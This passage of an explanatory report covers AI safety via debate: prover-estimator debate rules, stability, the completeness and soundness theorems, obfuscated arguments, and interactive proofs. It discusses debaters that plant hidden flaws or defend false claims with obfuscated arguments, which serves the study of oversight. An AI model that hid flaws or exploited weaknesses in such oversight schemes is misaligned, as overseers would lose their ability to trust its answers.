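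### The opening and the rounds

Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random number generator then produces a yes with that probability and a no otherwise. If the result matches Alice's answer, she earns a small opening reward. For example, if she answers yes and Bob says 0.8, she has an 80% chance of earning the reward.

Each round after that deals with one claim, for which Bob has already given a probability:

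1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every possible combination of true and false.
4. The random number generator picks one of these combinations, using Bob's probabilities. A simple rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "the claim is true if all its subclaims are", turns the combination into a verdict on the claim.
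5. Alice gains or loses according to how the verdict compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. She picks a subclaim for the next round. Bob's probability for it is the total he gave to all the combinations in which it is true.

Alice's reward for a round is

stake × s × (v − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The number s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Whatever she gains, Bob loses.

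This checks whether Bob's estimates agree with each other. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but his estimates for its subclaims imply a probability of 0.7. If Alice said that 0.3 was too low, she gains 0.4 times the stake on average. If she said it was too high, she loses the same amount. She must choose before she sees his estimates for the subclaims, because otherwise she could compare the two figures and profit from any mismatch without knowing anything about the claim.

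In the last round, the remaining claim is not split further. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for it, so she can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate has taken. A person then judges whether the claim is true, and this judgement replaces the random verdict in the formula. Only this last score depends on human judgement, since the earlier ones depend only on what Alice and Bob have said and on chance.

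### Small stakes first

The stake increases by a factor of ρ at each stage and reaches 1 at the human judgement. ρ is the stability number, which limits how strongly errors about the subclaims can affect the claim above them. For a claim that is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, ρ is 10. The stakes are then:

| Stage | One level of subclaims | Three levels of subclaims |
|---|---|---|
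| Opening reward | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| First split | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Second split | – | 0.01 |
| Third split | – | 0.1 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 1 |

The opening reward is tiny, but the protocol needs it. If Bob's estimates are honest and accurate, Alice has nothing to correct and earns nothing on average in the later rounds. Without the opening reward, she would do equally well with a right answer or a wrong one.

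It also gives Alice a reason to choose the more likely answer when nobody is sure. With one level of subclaims, if Bob puts the probability of yes at 0.6, Alice can expect a payoff of 0.006 for answering yes and 0.004 for answering no.

Bob could try to deny her the reward by always saying her answer is wrong. If she is right, the later rounds lower his reward for doing this.

### One false subclaim in ten

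Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater has any idea which. A person can judge any of the ten directly.

Under the older rule, Bob had to choose one claim to challenge. He would pick the false one in one debate out of ten and lose the other nine, even though he knew from the start that Alice was wrong.

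Under the new rules, Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward. She then presents her ten subclaims, which have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false. Bob gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim, and 0 to the other 1,014. Each subclaim is therefore true with probability 0.9, but the ten are never all true. The verdict on the main claim is always "false", which agrees with Bob's opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing in this round, whatever she said about that estimate.

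She now picks one of the subclaims, and a person judges it. These are her possible scores:

| Alice says 0.9 is | Subclaim is true (9 times in 10) | Subclaim is false (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| about right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

If she always says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average score is zero. Picking a different subclaim doesn't help, because they all look the same to her. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that her guesses about Bob's errors will be "no better than a coin flip". In this example her guesses can be right more often than a coin flip, but they don't raise her average score.

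Bob has to give the right probability for each subclaim. If he said 0.8, Alice could say "too low" and gain 0.1 on average. If he said 0.97, she could say "too high" and gain 0.07 on average. Here he can calculate the right probability by counting. In less regular cases he has to find estimates that Alice cannot beat, and he may need more computing power than she does.

### Why Bob gives a joint distribution

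It would be simpler for Bob to give ten separate probabilities of 0.9, but if the random number generator treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would come out true about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This would contradict his opening estimate of 0. Alice could say that 0 was too low and gain 0.35 times the stake on average, with an argument she knows is false.

Barnes and Christiano's rules dealt with the same difficulty by letting a debater give the probability of one claim assuming another was true. A joint distribution contains these conditional probabilities for all the subclaims.

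But every extra subclaim doubles the number of combinations. Twenty subclaims have more than a million, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts and has to use more levels.

### The hidden factor again

The same method works when the flaw is several levels down. Alice earlier claimed that 993,673 is prime and split the claim three times, into ten parts each time. Neither debater can factor the number, but suppose both know that it has exactly one prime factor below 1,000.

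Bob's estimates now go like this:

- Each range of a hundred numbers has a 0.9 chance of containing no factor.
- Alice picks one and splits it into ten. Bob gives a probability of 0.9 to the combination in which none of the ten smaller ranges contains a factor, and 0.01 to each combination in which exactly one does. This agrees with his earlier 0.9, and each smaller range has a 0.99 chance of containing no factor.
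- After the next split, each single number has a 0.999 chance of not being a factor.

The judge then tests one number by division. If Alice says that 0.999 is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Her average gain is again zero, whereas under the older rule the same argument won almost every time.

Bob still doesn't know where the factor is, and the judge will probably never see it. Bob only has to state his own uncertainty honestly at each level.

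### An honest prover with a difficult opponent

Now suppose Alice's answer is right because all ten subclaims are true, and she knows they are. An honest Bob gives the main claim a probability of 1, and Alice collects the opening reward of 0.01. He also gives every subclaim a probability of 1. His estimates agree with each other and with the judge, so there are no further gains or losses.

Bob could try to avoid losing that 0.01 by treating Alice's argument as if it were obfuscated and giving the same estimates as before, 0 for the main claim and 0.9 for each subclaim. These estimates are consistent with each other, so he loses nothing at the first split. But Alice can then pick any subclaim and say that 0.9 is too low. The judge finds the subclaim true, and she gains 0.1. If the argument were false, she would occasionally lose 0.9, which would cancel these gains. Here every subclaim is true,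 so she never takes that loss, and Bob loses 0.1 instead of 0.01.

He could also start telling the truth partway through, by estimating 0 for the main claim and then 1 for each subclaim. His subclaim estimates imply that the main claim is certain to be true. Alice has already said that 0 was too low, so here too she gains the full stake of 0.1 for the first split.

Bob can make Alice lose for a while by lying more carefully. Suppose he opens with 0.9. After seeing the subclaims, he gives a probability of 0.5 to all ten being true and 0.05 to each combination with one false subclaim. Alice was right to say 0.9 was too low, but the check compares it with Bob's new estimates, which make the claim only 50% likely, so she loses 0.4 times the stake on average. Each subclaim now has a probability of 0.95, so she gains only 0.05 at the human judgement.

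If every stage had a stake of 1, this lie would benefit Bob. Alice would receive 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55 on average, instead of the 1 she would get from an honest opponent. With the increasing stakes, her average is

0.009 − 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.019,

which is almost twice the 0.01 that an honest Bob would have cost himself. The stakes grow tenfold because Bob can turn an error about the main claim into ten errors about the subclaims, each a tenth of the size. A tenfold larger stake makes up for the smaller error.

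The judge still can't tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one by watching a single debate. In nine out of ten debates about the false argument, Alice picks a true subclaim and gains 0.1, just as she does when she is honest and Bob is exaggerating his doubts. The two cases differ only in her average score, so the protocol is mainly a way to train debaters, who can learn from their scores over many debates.

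### Reviewing one giant function

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a proposed code change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either.

In a debate about this code, Alice would be the author. She would say that the function works and split this into claims about its parts, such as that it reads the input file correctly, handles missing values and converts the dates. She should also claim that nothing else in the function affects the result, since otherwise she could leave out the part with the bug.

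Bob would be the reviewer. Under the older rule, he would have had to choose the part with the bug. Now he can say that each part is probably fine but the whole function almost certainly isn't. Alice picks the part where she thinks he is most wrong, perhaps the date conversion, and says he is too pessimistic about it. She splits that part into smaller pieces, Bob estimates how likely each is to be correct, and they continue until only a few lines are left. A person then reads those lines or runs them on an example and decides whether they work.

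If Alice doesn't know whether the date conversion works, she has no advantage over Bob's estimates. She would do better with several short functions that she had tested and understood, because she could then recognise when Bob doubted one that worked. The scoring therefore favours code that its author can defend piece by piece. This seems sensible, although it could count against a tangled program that happened to work.

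A language model in Bob's role could produce its estimates by answering the same question many times and counting how often it answers "true". Alternatively, a program could read the probability that the model assigns to "true" as its next word. Bob should also get several training updates for each one Alice gets. This gives him time to adapt to her current way of arguing, so she is less likely to be rewarded for a trick that he could soon learn to counter.

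Training setups may have to depart from the exact rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small language models as the prover and estimator, and trained the estimator by comparing its probabilities with stronger models' labels for the subclaims. This makes training simpler, but it requires a reliable label for every subclaim the estimator is trained on. The original scoring requires an outside judgement only on the last claim in the debate, which is an advantage if most of the other claims are too hard for anyone to judge.

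### When Alice knows where the bug is

One reader of the forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the ten-subclaim example, suppose Alice planted the flaw herself and Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. She picks a subclaim she knows is correct, says 0.9 is too low, and gains 0.1 every time, which is ten times what she would gain for a correct answer against an honest Bob.

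If Bob also knew where the bug was, he could give that part a probability of 0 and the others 1, and Alice would gain nothing. Irving replied that the protocol is meant for debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that could see her reasoning or context. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The protocol therefore needs some condition of the form "B knows what A knows".

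This is a real restriction. Training can easily start with two copies of the same model, but they may learn different things once one is rewarded for proving and the other for estimating. In this example, Alice also writes the code, so she may know things about it that Bob would have to work out by reading it.

Barnes commented that the technical work impressed her, but that she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Irving agreed. In a later comment, Barnes said she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The new rules don't help a long, fragile honest argument unless the honest debater can find a stable enough version of it.

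Irving was still cautious a year later. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in June 2026, he said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Choosing a subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules without the estimates and the betting. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

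Their example is a claim that most of the correct published papers on a subject support a certain statistical assumption. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support it. If the true share is no more than half, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she relies on. Bob can pick one of the papers she relies on at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error, without knowing which papers are bad. But if Alice relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

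In the example with ten subclaims, Bob would object if the limit on sensitivity was below ten. If the limit was ten or more, he would pick one subclaim at random and find the false one a tenth of the time, as he did under the older rule. But everyone now expects him to miss it in most debates, so the debaters repeat the whole debate, and one exposed lie is enough to reject Alice's answer. If Bob had a one in four chance of picking the false subclaim at each of three levels, he would catch her in about one debate out of 64, and they would need nearly 300 debates for a 99% chance of exposing a false answer.

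## What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The completeness theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average reward, however Bob plays. The soundness theorem limits the reward a dishonest Alice can get against a capable Bob. Both bounds depend on the small opening reward, which is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels of subclaims. With three levels and ρ = 4, it is 1/256.

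For completeness, suppose that Alice knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim in her argument, and that each split is ρ-stable. Then she has a strategy that gives her

average reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against every possible Bob, even one with unlimited computing power.

For soundness, take any strategy Alice might use, honest or not. Some Bob, larger than Alice by a limited factor, can hold her to

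average reward ≤ (c + ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹,

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The allowance ε can be as small as Bob likes, but a smaller ε costs him more computing power.

If Alice is right about 60% of questions and ε is 0.1, she can earn at most 0.7/256, or about 0.0027. An honest Alice who knew all the answers would earn at least 0.0039. This tiny difference is supposed to teach her to be right.

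### How far an error can spread

ρ-stability limits how much Bob can lie about a claim by lying a little about each of its subclaims. Let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let tᵢ be the same for subclaim i. If Bob gives subclaim i the probability pᵢ, a split is ρ-stable when

|P(verdict is "true") − t| ≤ ρ × max |pᵢ − tᵢ|

for every joint distribution Bob could give. So if none of his estimates for the subclaims is off by more than 0.01, the probability they imply for the claim is off by at most 0.01ρ.

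Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. To reverse the verdict, Bob has to pretend that at least ten of those 40 don't support it. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly by choosing a different ten each time, each of the 40 studies is among the ten a quarter of the time. To make the verdict "false" with certainty, he must therefore give at least one supporting study a probability of 0.75 or lower when the correct probability is 1. An error of 1 about the claim requires an error of at least 0.25 about some study, so ρ is 4.

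The value of ρ depends on how close the vote is:

| Studies in favour, out of 60 | Studies that must be wrong to reverse the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 45 | 15 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 35 | 5 | 7 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 |

A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is as fragile as the last row. For such a chain, ρ equals the number of steps. In the example with ten subclaims, Bob ruled out the main claim while giving each subclaim a probability of 0.9, so ρ was 10.

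Li and colleagues show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to measure how many places a randomised checker must look to verify an untrusted proof. ρ also resembles the K-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, except that K describes a whole computation, whereas ρ describes a single split.

A broad majority is stable because it rests on many studies, but more studies also mean more work for Bob, whose joint distribution over 60 studies would cover about 10¹⁸ combinations. Alice would have to sort the studies into small groups, which adds levels, and the errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each extra level.

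Real arguments may also be stable in most places and fragile in one. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, AISI expects most computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might first interpret a vague question and then present plenty of evidence for the answer. However robust the evidence, it would be worthless if the debater had misread the question. The 2025 theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, including Bob, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

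### Why an honest Alice gets her reward

In the proof of completeness, Alice answers truthfully, says Bob's estimates are too low for true claims and too high for false ones, and always picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. She can do this because she knows all the answers.

Take an argument with three levels. Let e₃ be Bob's error about the main claim, and e₂, e₁ and e₀ his errors about the subclaims Alice picks next. At the first split, she gains to the extent that the new verdict is closer to the truth than Bob's opening estimate was. Stability says that the new verdict is off by at most ρe₂, since e₂ is his largest error about any subclaim. The stake is 1/ρ³, so she gains at least (e₃ − ρe₂)/ρ³ on average. The same reasoning applies to each later split:

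| Stage | Alice's average gain is at least |
|---|---|
| First split | e₃/ρ³ − e₂/ρ² |
| Second split | e₂/ρ² − e₁/ρ |
| Third split | e₁/ρ − e₀ |
| Human judgement | e₀ |

Each amount that Alice might lose in one row comes back to her in the next. When she adds up the column, everything cancels except e₃/ρ³. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. She also has the opening reward, which averages (1 − e₃)/ρ⁴ because Bob's error reduces her chance of getting it. Her total is therefore at least

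(1 − e₃)/ρ⁴ + e₃/ρ³,

which is never less than 1/ρ⁴, since ρ is at least 1.

Bob can therefore choose when to take a loss, but he can't avoid one. With ρ = 4, suppose he gives a true claim a probability of 0 and then makes his errors as small as stability allows, which is 1/4 at the first split, 1/16 at the second and 1/64 at the third. His estimates may agree with each other at every level, so Alice gains nothing until the human judgement. She then gains 1/64, which is four times the 1/256 that Bob avoided losing at the start.

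The proof requires Alice to be able to locate Bob's largest error. AISI lists weakening this requirement as an open problem, since a real debater might know that a claim is true without knowing which of its parts an opponent misjudged most.

### Why only completeness needs stability

Suppose the organisers of a debate set ρ to 4, but Alice's only argument is a chain with a true ρ of 10. She correctly says 999,983 is prime and rules out factors range by range, as she tried to do for 993,673.

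Bob pretends that the number has one hidden factor below 1,000. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 and the later claims 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, just as an honest Bob would for a composite number. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the splits. At the end, the judge confirms that some number isn't a factor, and Alice gains 0.001. If her argument had been stable enough, the completeness theorem would have guaranteed her at least 0.0039.

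Setting ρ to 10 restores the guarantee, because the opening reward is then only 0.0001. But when ρ equals the number of subclaims, the guaranteed reward shrinks at least as fast as the number of claims at the bottom of the tree grows. The training signal becomes so weak that debate saves no work compared with checking the whole argument.

The soundness theorem has no such condition. When Alice lies, Bob only needs estimates that she can't beat, and he can find these whether her argument is fragile or stable. In the example of ten subclaims with one false, ρ was 10 and Alice still gained nothing on average.

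This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety". Alice may go unrewarded for a true answer if she has no stable argument for it, but she still gets no reward for a false answer.

This is a weaker kind of safety than it sounds, because training pushes Alice towards the truth only if the truth earns more reward. When neither answer earns any, she has no reason to prefer one. AISI says that the debate "could output anything" on problems with no perfect answer, because the theorems don't restrict the output there. It suggests looking for a theorem about honesty instead of correctness, so that debate would at least return a model's best guess. One possible definition counts Alice as honest if no small program built from the debaters' own abilities could do much better than chance at telling which of her answers were wrong. Nobody has yet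 turned this into a protocol with weaker requirements.

### Estimates that Alice cannot beat

The soundness proof has to construct a Bob who uses only what he could work out himself, yet leaves Alice nothing to exploit. It does this through outcome indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities don't have to be close to the truth as long as Alice can't tell the two apart, meaning that none of her strategies for picking a subclaim and saying "too low" or "too high" would earn much on average.

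The proof builds such a Bob by online gradient descent, a method that corrects a set of numbers step by step, each time in the direction that reduces the latest error:

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test, based on Alice's strategy, that tells his estimates apart from the true answers by at least some small amount δ, on average over all the questions.
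3. Change his estimates slightly in the direction the test indicates, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds by as much as δ.

Suppose Bob has given each of ten parts of a program a 0.9 chance of working, and Alice has noticed that the last part is usually the broken one. She can gain by picking that part and saying "too high", so the procedure lowers Bob's estimate for it. If she then finds a pattern she can exploit in how the program handles dates, the procedure corrects for that too.

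The corrections must eventually stop, because each one brings Bob's estimates closer to the truth by at least some minimum amount, and they started only a limited distance away. For q subclaims, there are at most about 2^q/δ² corrections. The finished Bob is a program that starts from equal probabilities and applies the list of corrections, without containing the true answers.

Bob's program can call on Alice's strategy at every step, which is how the theorem formalizes the requirement that "B knows what A knows". If Alice planted a bug and always steers the debate to the date conversion, which she knows is sound, Bob can check what she would pick, infer what she knows from that choice, and raise his estimate for that part to 1. The forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving describes this as playing Alice against herself.

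Against this Bob, Alice gets the opening reward about as often as she is right, because his opening estimate looks like the truth to her. In each later round, her gain depends on the difference between Bob's old estimate for a claim and the verdict that his new estimates imply. She cannot distinguish the old or new estimates from the truth, and if the rule for combining subclaims is valid, the true subclaims imply the true verdict. So the difference adds almost nothing to her reward, and over all the rounds she gains at most a small multiple of dδ from these differences.

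But nobody can run this procedure. Step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential time to find. For an obfuscated argument, finding those answers would mean locating the flaw. The proof shows that a suitable list of corrections exists and is not too long, but it doesn't give a way to find the list.

AISI thinks the exponential time is probably necessary, and asks for a proof of this or for natural assumptions that would avoid it. The practical hope is that ordinary training will find a good enough Bob. This hope has some basis, because training also corrects a model wherever an opponent beats it. But training relies on the scores of actual debates, each of which ends in a single human judgement, while the procedure in the proof can look up everything.

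### The mistake in the 2025 rules

The first version of the protocol, published in June 2025, carried the wrong one of Bob's probabilities into the next round. Bob estimated the subclaims in order, and his estimate for each could depend on whether the earlier ones were true. The random number generator drew true or false for each subclaim in turn. When Alice then picked a subclaim, the protocol carried forward Bob's probability for it given the results drawn for the earlier ones.

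Those results are random draws and say nothing about which subclaims are really true. Alice could therefore make money from an honest Bob. In the example with one false subclaim in ten, suppose she always picks the tenth:

- In one debate out of ten, the generator makes the first nine subclaims true. Since one of the ten must be false, Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is 0. In reality it still has a 0.9 chance of being true, so Alice says "too low" and gains 0.9 on average.
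- In the other nine, the generator makes one of the first nine false. Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is then 1, so she says "too high" and gains 0.1 on average.

Her overall average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though she knows the argument is false. Bob could prevent this by treating the subclaims as independent, but his estimates would then contradict his opening estimate of 0.

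The July 2026 revision fixed the rules by carrying forward Bob's total probability for the subclaim, called its marginal probability. In this example, that probability is 0.9 whatever the generator draws, and Alice's average gain is zero.

The repair also affects what counts as a stable argument. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving said that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They used von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, which replaces each part with several copies and takes a majority vote. If three independent pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. So each vote could make the errors smaller, and the 2025 version required ρ to be less than 1.

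Once the rules use marginal probabilities, Bob can say there is a 10% chance that all three pieces are wrong together. Each estimate is then off by 0.1, and so is the majority. Under the definition of stability that allows every joint distribution, ρ is at least 1 for any verdict that the subclaims can change, and the earlier argument from independent evidence doesn't carry over directly. Extra evidence still helps keep ρ small, as in the table of 60 studies, but it can't make errors shrink from one level to the next.

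### When Alice commits first

The soundness theorem guarantees that for each Alice there is a Bob who does well against her, but not that any single Bob does well against every Alice. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore analyse the game as a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. She commits to a strategy knowing that Bob will respond to it as well as he can.

Together, the two theorems imply that if Alice has stable arguments for every question and knows all the answers, she answers at least 1 − ε of the questions correctly in this equilibrium. She could commit to honesty and earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so her equilibrium strategy must earn at least that much. But Bob can limit her to at most (c + ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹, where c is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, so c must be at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, she answers at least 90% of the questions correctly.

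If she has stable arguments for only 70% of the questions, the same calculation gives a guarantee of 60%. She can still answer the others honestly and say "about right" in every round without penalty.

Alice's average score could also serve as a check on training. If Bob is well trained, her score times ρᵈ⁺¹, minus ε, is a lower limit on the share of questions she gets right. This figure is meaningless if Bob is badly trained, because Alice's score could come from his mistakes.

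The guarantee is sensitive to small failures in training. With three levels and ρ = 4, if Alice and Bob each earn 0.0002 less than they could, their combined shortfall is about a tenth of the opening reward, and the guaranteed share of correct answers falls from 90% to just under 80%. Noise in the human judgements, which have a stake of 1, could easily hide differences of this size.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Alice could be wrong about one question in ten and still satisfy the theorem, even if all her wrong answers were about the same drug.

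Li and colleagues proved stronger guarantees for the same class of stable problems with their simpler rules. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the honest strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. They expect training to reach this kind of equilibrium much more easily, since neither debater has to keep adapting to the other's latest strategy.

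### The cost of the estimator

We can work out the bound on Bob's size for a small argument with ten subclaims per split, three levels, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.1. The calculation is this report's, not Brown-Cohen and Irving's, and it sets every constant the theorem leaves unspecified to 1.

The opening reward is 1/256. To keep Alice's extra gains within a tenth of that, Bob's estimates must be indistinguishable from the truth to within

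δ = 0.1/256 ≈ 0.0004.

Ten subclaims have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the number of corrections is about

1,024/δ² ≈ 6.7 billion.

Each correction changes up to 1,024 probabilities, which brings the total to about 7 trillion operations, many of them calls to Alice. The full bound is larger because it also includes factors for the number of subclaims, the number of levels and the length of the question.

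The whole argument has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 claims at the bottom. Bob could simply read them all.

A theorem like this is about growth, so a poor result for a small argument is not surprising. But a deeper argument doesn't help when ρ is 4. In terms of q, the number of subclaims per split, the bound is roughly

4^q × ρ²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾/ε²,

while the number of claims at the bottom is qᵈ. Each further level multiplies the bound by ρ² = 16 and the number of claims by 10, so Bob falls further behind. He gains on the full argument only if ρ² is less than q, so ρ apparently has to be below √q, which is about 3.2 for ten subclaims.

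If ρ is 2, as it is for a majority vote in which all ten subclaims are true, each level multiplies the bound by only 4. Bob still doesn't break even until the argument has 22 levels and 10²² claims at the bottom.

These figures are upper limits on the computing time Bob needs, and a real Bob might need far less. In the examples with ten subclaims and with the hidden factor, he could find the right probabilities by counting. A trained model would presumably use rules of thumb that apply to many arguments instead of a list of billions of corrections. The person still makes only one judgement per debate but, given these limits, the theorem gives no reason to expect debate to reduce computing time on arguments of ordinary size.

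AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors from the bound or prove that they are necessary. It also asks for protocols in which Bob needs a smaller computing advantage over Alice.

The requirement that ρ be below √q comes from this proof. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob finds a lie in at least one debate in ρᵈ, or one in 64 for the same argument. The number of repetitions therefore grows with ρᵈ instead of ρ²ᵈ, and the debaters do less work than reading everything would take whenever ρ is below q and the argument is deep enough. Bob also avoids the long list of corrections.

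They also proved that no procedure can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. If an argument has d levels, sensitivity ρ at every split and different questions at the bottom, any procedure that gets the right answer at least 90% of the time must ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ of those questions. That is 52 questions when ρ = 4 and d = 3, and 800 for a chain in which all 1,000 steps must hold. The bound applies even if Bob is honest, can see the whole tree and can question Alice as much as he likes.

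### True arguments that are still rejected

Barnes's objection that the protocol doesn't solve the 2020 examples concerns these honest but fragile arguments. Jacob Pfau replied on the forum, wondering whether she had already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. If not, he thought, the new theorems should change her mind. She answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was to do this without rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

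By this standard, prover-estimator debate doesn't do enough. It rejects the false argument about 993,673 without anyone having to find the factor, which the older rules could not do. But it gives the true argument about 999,983 almost no reward unless ρ is set so high that the debate saves nothing. Barnes noted that the 2025 stability condition, with ρ below 1, rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct". The revised rules allow such proofs, but the debate then saves nothing.

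She saw two ways in which obfuscated arguments might not matter much. They could be rare in practice. Her method of building them might fail for many claims, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Debaters might also usually have a short, stable argument for whatever they know. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one from Christiano about unsupervised translation, where a system learns to translate without seeing any translations. Such a system may know what a sentence means from many small regularities in the text, but have no compact argument for it.

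Her other hope was for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw. Mathematicians who understand primality tests can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, even if a full proof for laypeople would be very long. If Alice's argument follows the way both debaters understand the subject, Bob would know which branch to attack if one were flawed, so his failure to attack any would be good evidence for her. In the search for factors, neither debater would know where to look. Prover-estimator debate depends only on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, so it treats a long proof that both debaters understand the same as a long search that neither can follow.

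Irving added that Alice's knowledge is a separate requirement, because a mathematical trick could easily achieve stability alone. The debaters could rewrite a problem as a polynomial whose values at a great many points all carry information about the answer. This would create any amount of supporting evidence, but Alice would not know most of those values. A useful argument has to be stable, compact and made of claims that the debaters can judge. Barnes pointed out that stability and compactness trade off against each other.

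The lower bound from Li and colleagues strengthens her objection in one respect, since it shows that cleverer scoring can't fix a fragile chain if all Bob knows about the steps is what he learns by asking. It doesn't rule out her second hope, that Bob recognises a bad step by other means. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

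Pfau suggested a way to study empirically how many true claims have stable arguments. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge can't see, and argue over whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't find the answer by checking the logic. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

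## Using one prover instead of two debaters

An interactive proof uses one prover instead of the two AI systems with opposing interests that debate requires. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time judge with a supply of random numbers can decide by questioning a single untrusted prover. Shamir's 1992 theorem shows that IP = PSPACE, which is also the class that a judge can decide with two perfect debaters, so in theory one prover can achieve as much as two.

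The proof turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that all four settings of two switches satisfy "x or y". Only three do, because the formula fails when both switches are off. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the polynomial x + y − xy is 1 when at least one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so its values over the four settings add up to the true count. With 1,000 switches there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values to add, so the judge questions Alice instead:

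1. The judge asks for the total over both settings of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Alice needs a total of 4, so she gives 2x + 1.
2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5. Alice's formula gives 11, but the true one gives 6.
3. The judge asks for the polynomial with x = 5, as a formula in y. The true formula is 5 − 4y. Alice needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 11, so she gives 10 − 9y.
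4. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7. Alice's formula gives −53. The judge puts 5 and 7 into the original polynomial, gets −23 and rejects her claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the judge picks at random from a million numbers, Alice has at most a one in a million chance of escaping detection at each step. Random challenges were useless in the debate about primes because Alice could hide her lie in a single number, but here a lie about the total makes her formula wrong almost everywhere. The full proof for PSPACE also has to keep the degree of the polynomials low, since curves of high degree can cross many times.

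### Why the proof fails with an oracle

In the last step, the judge used the values 5 and 7 for switches that can only be 0 or 1. This works for a polynomial but not for a person's judgement, which is only defined when the switches are 0 or 1. Suppose y records whether a study was randomised, and the formula depends on whether a person finds the study convincing. Nobody can say how convincing the study would be if y were 7.

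A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, citing a 1994 proof, that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. With a random oracle, there are almost certainly PSPACE questions that no single prover can settle for a polynomial-time judge.

The debate theorem does relativize, because the judge's procedure H can query an oracle without affecting the argument that exactly one debater can force a win.

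According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), AISI's alignment team argued in 2025 that results about interactive proofs matter for AI safety only if they relativize. The team's reason was that we can ask people questions, but we have no circuit for human judgement that we could turn into a polynomial. This is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply when a program such as Lean does all the checking, because the program's code is available and algebraic methods still work.

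### What a single prover cannot do

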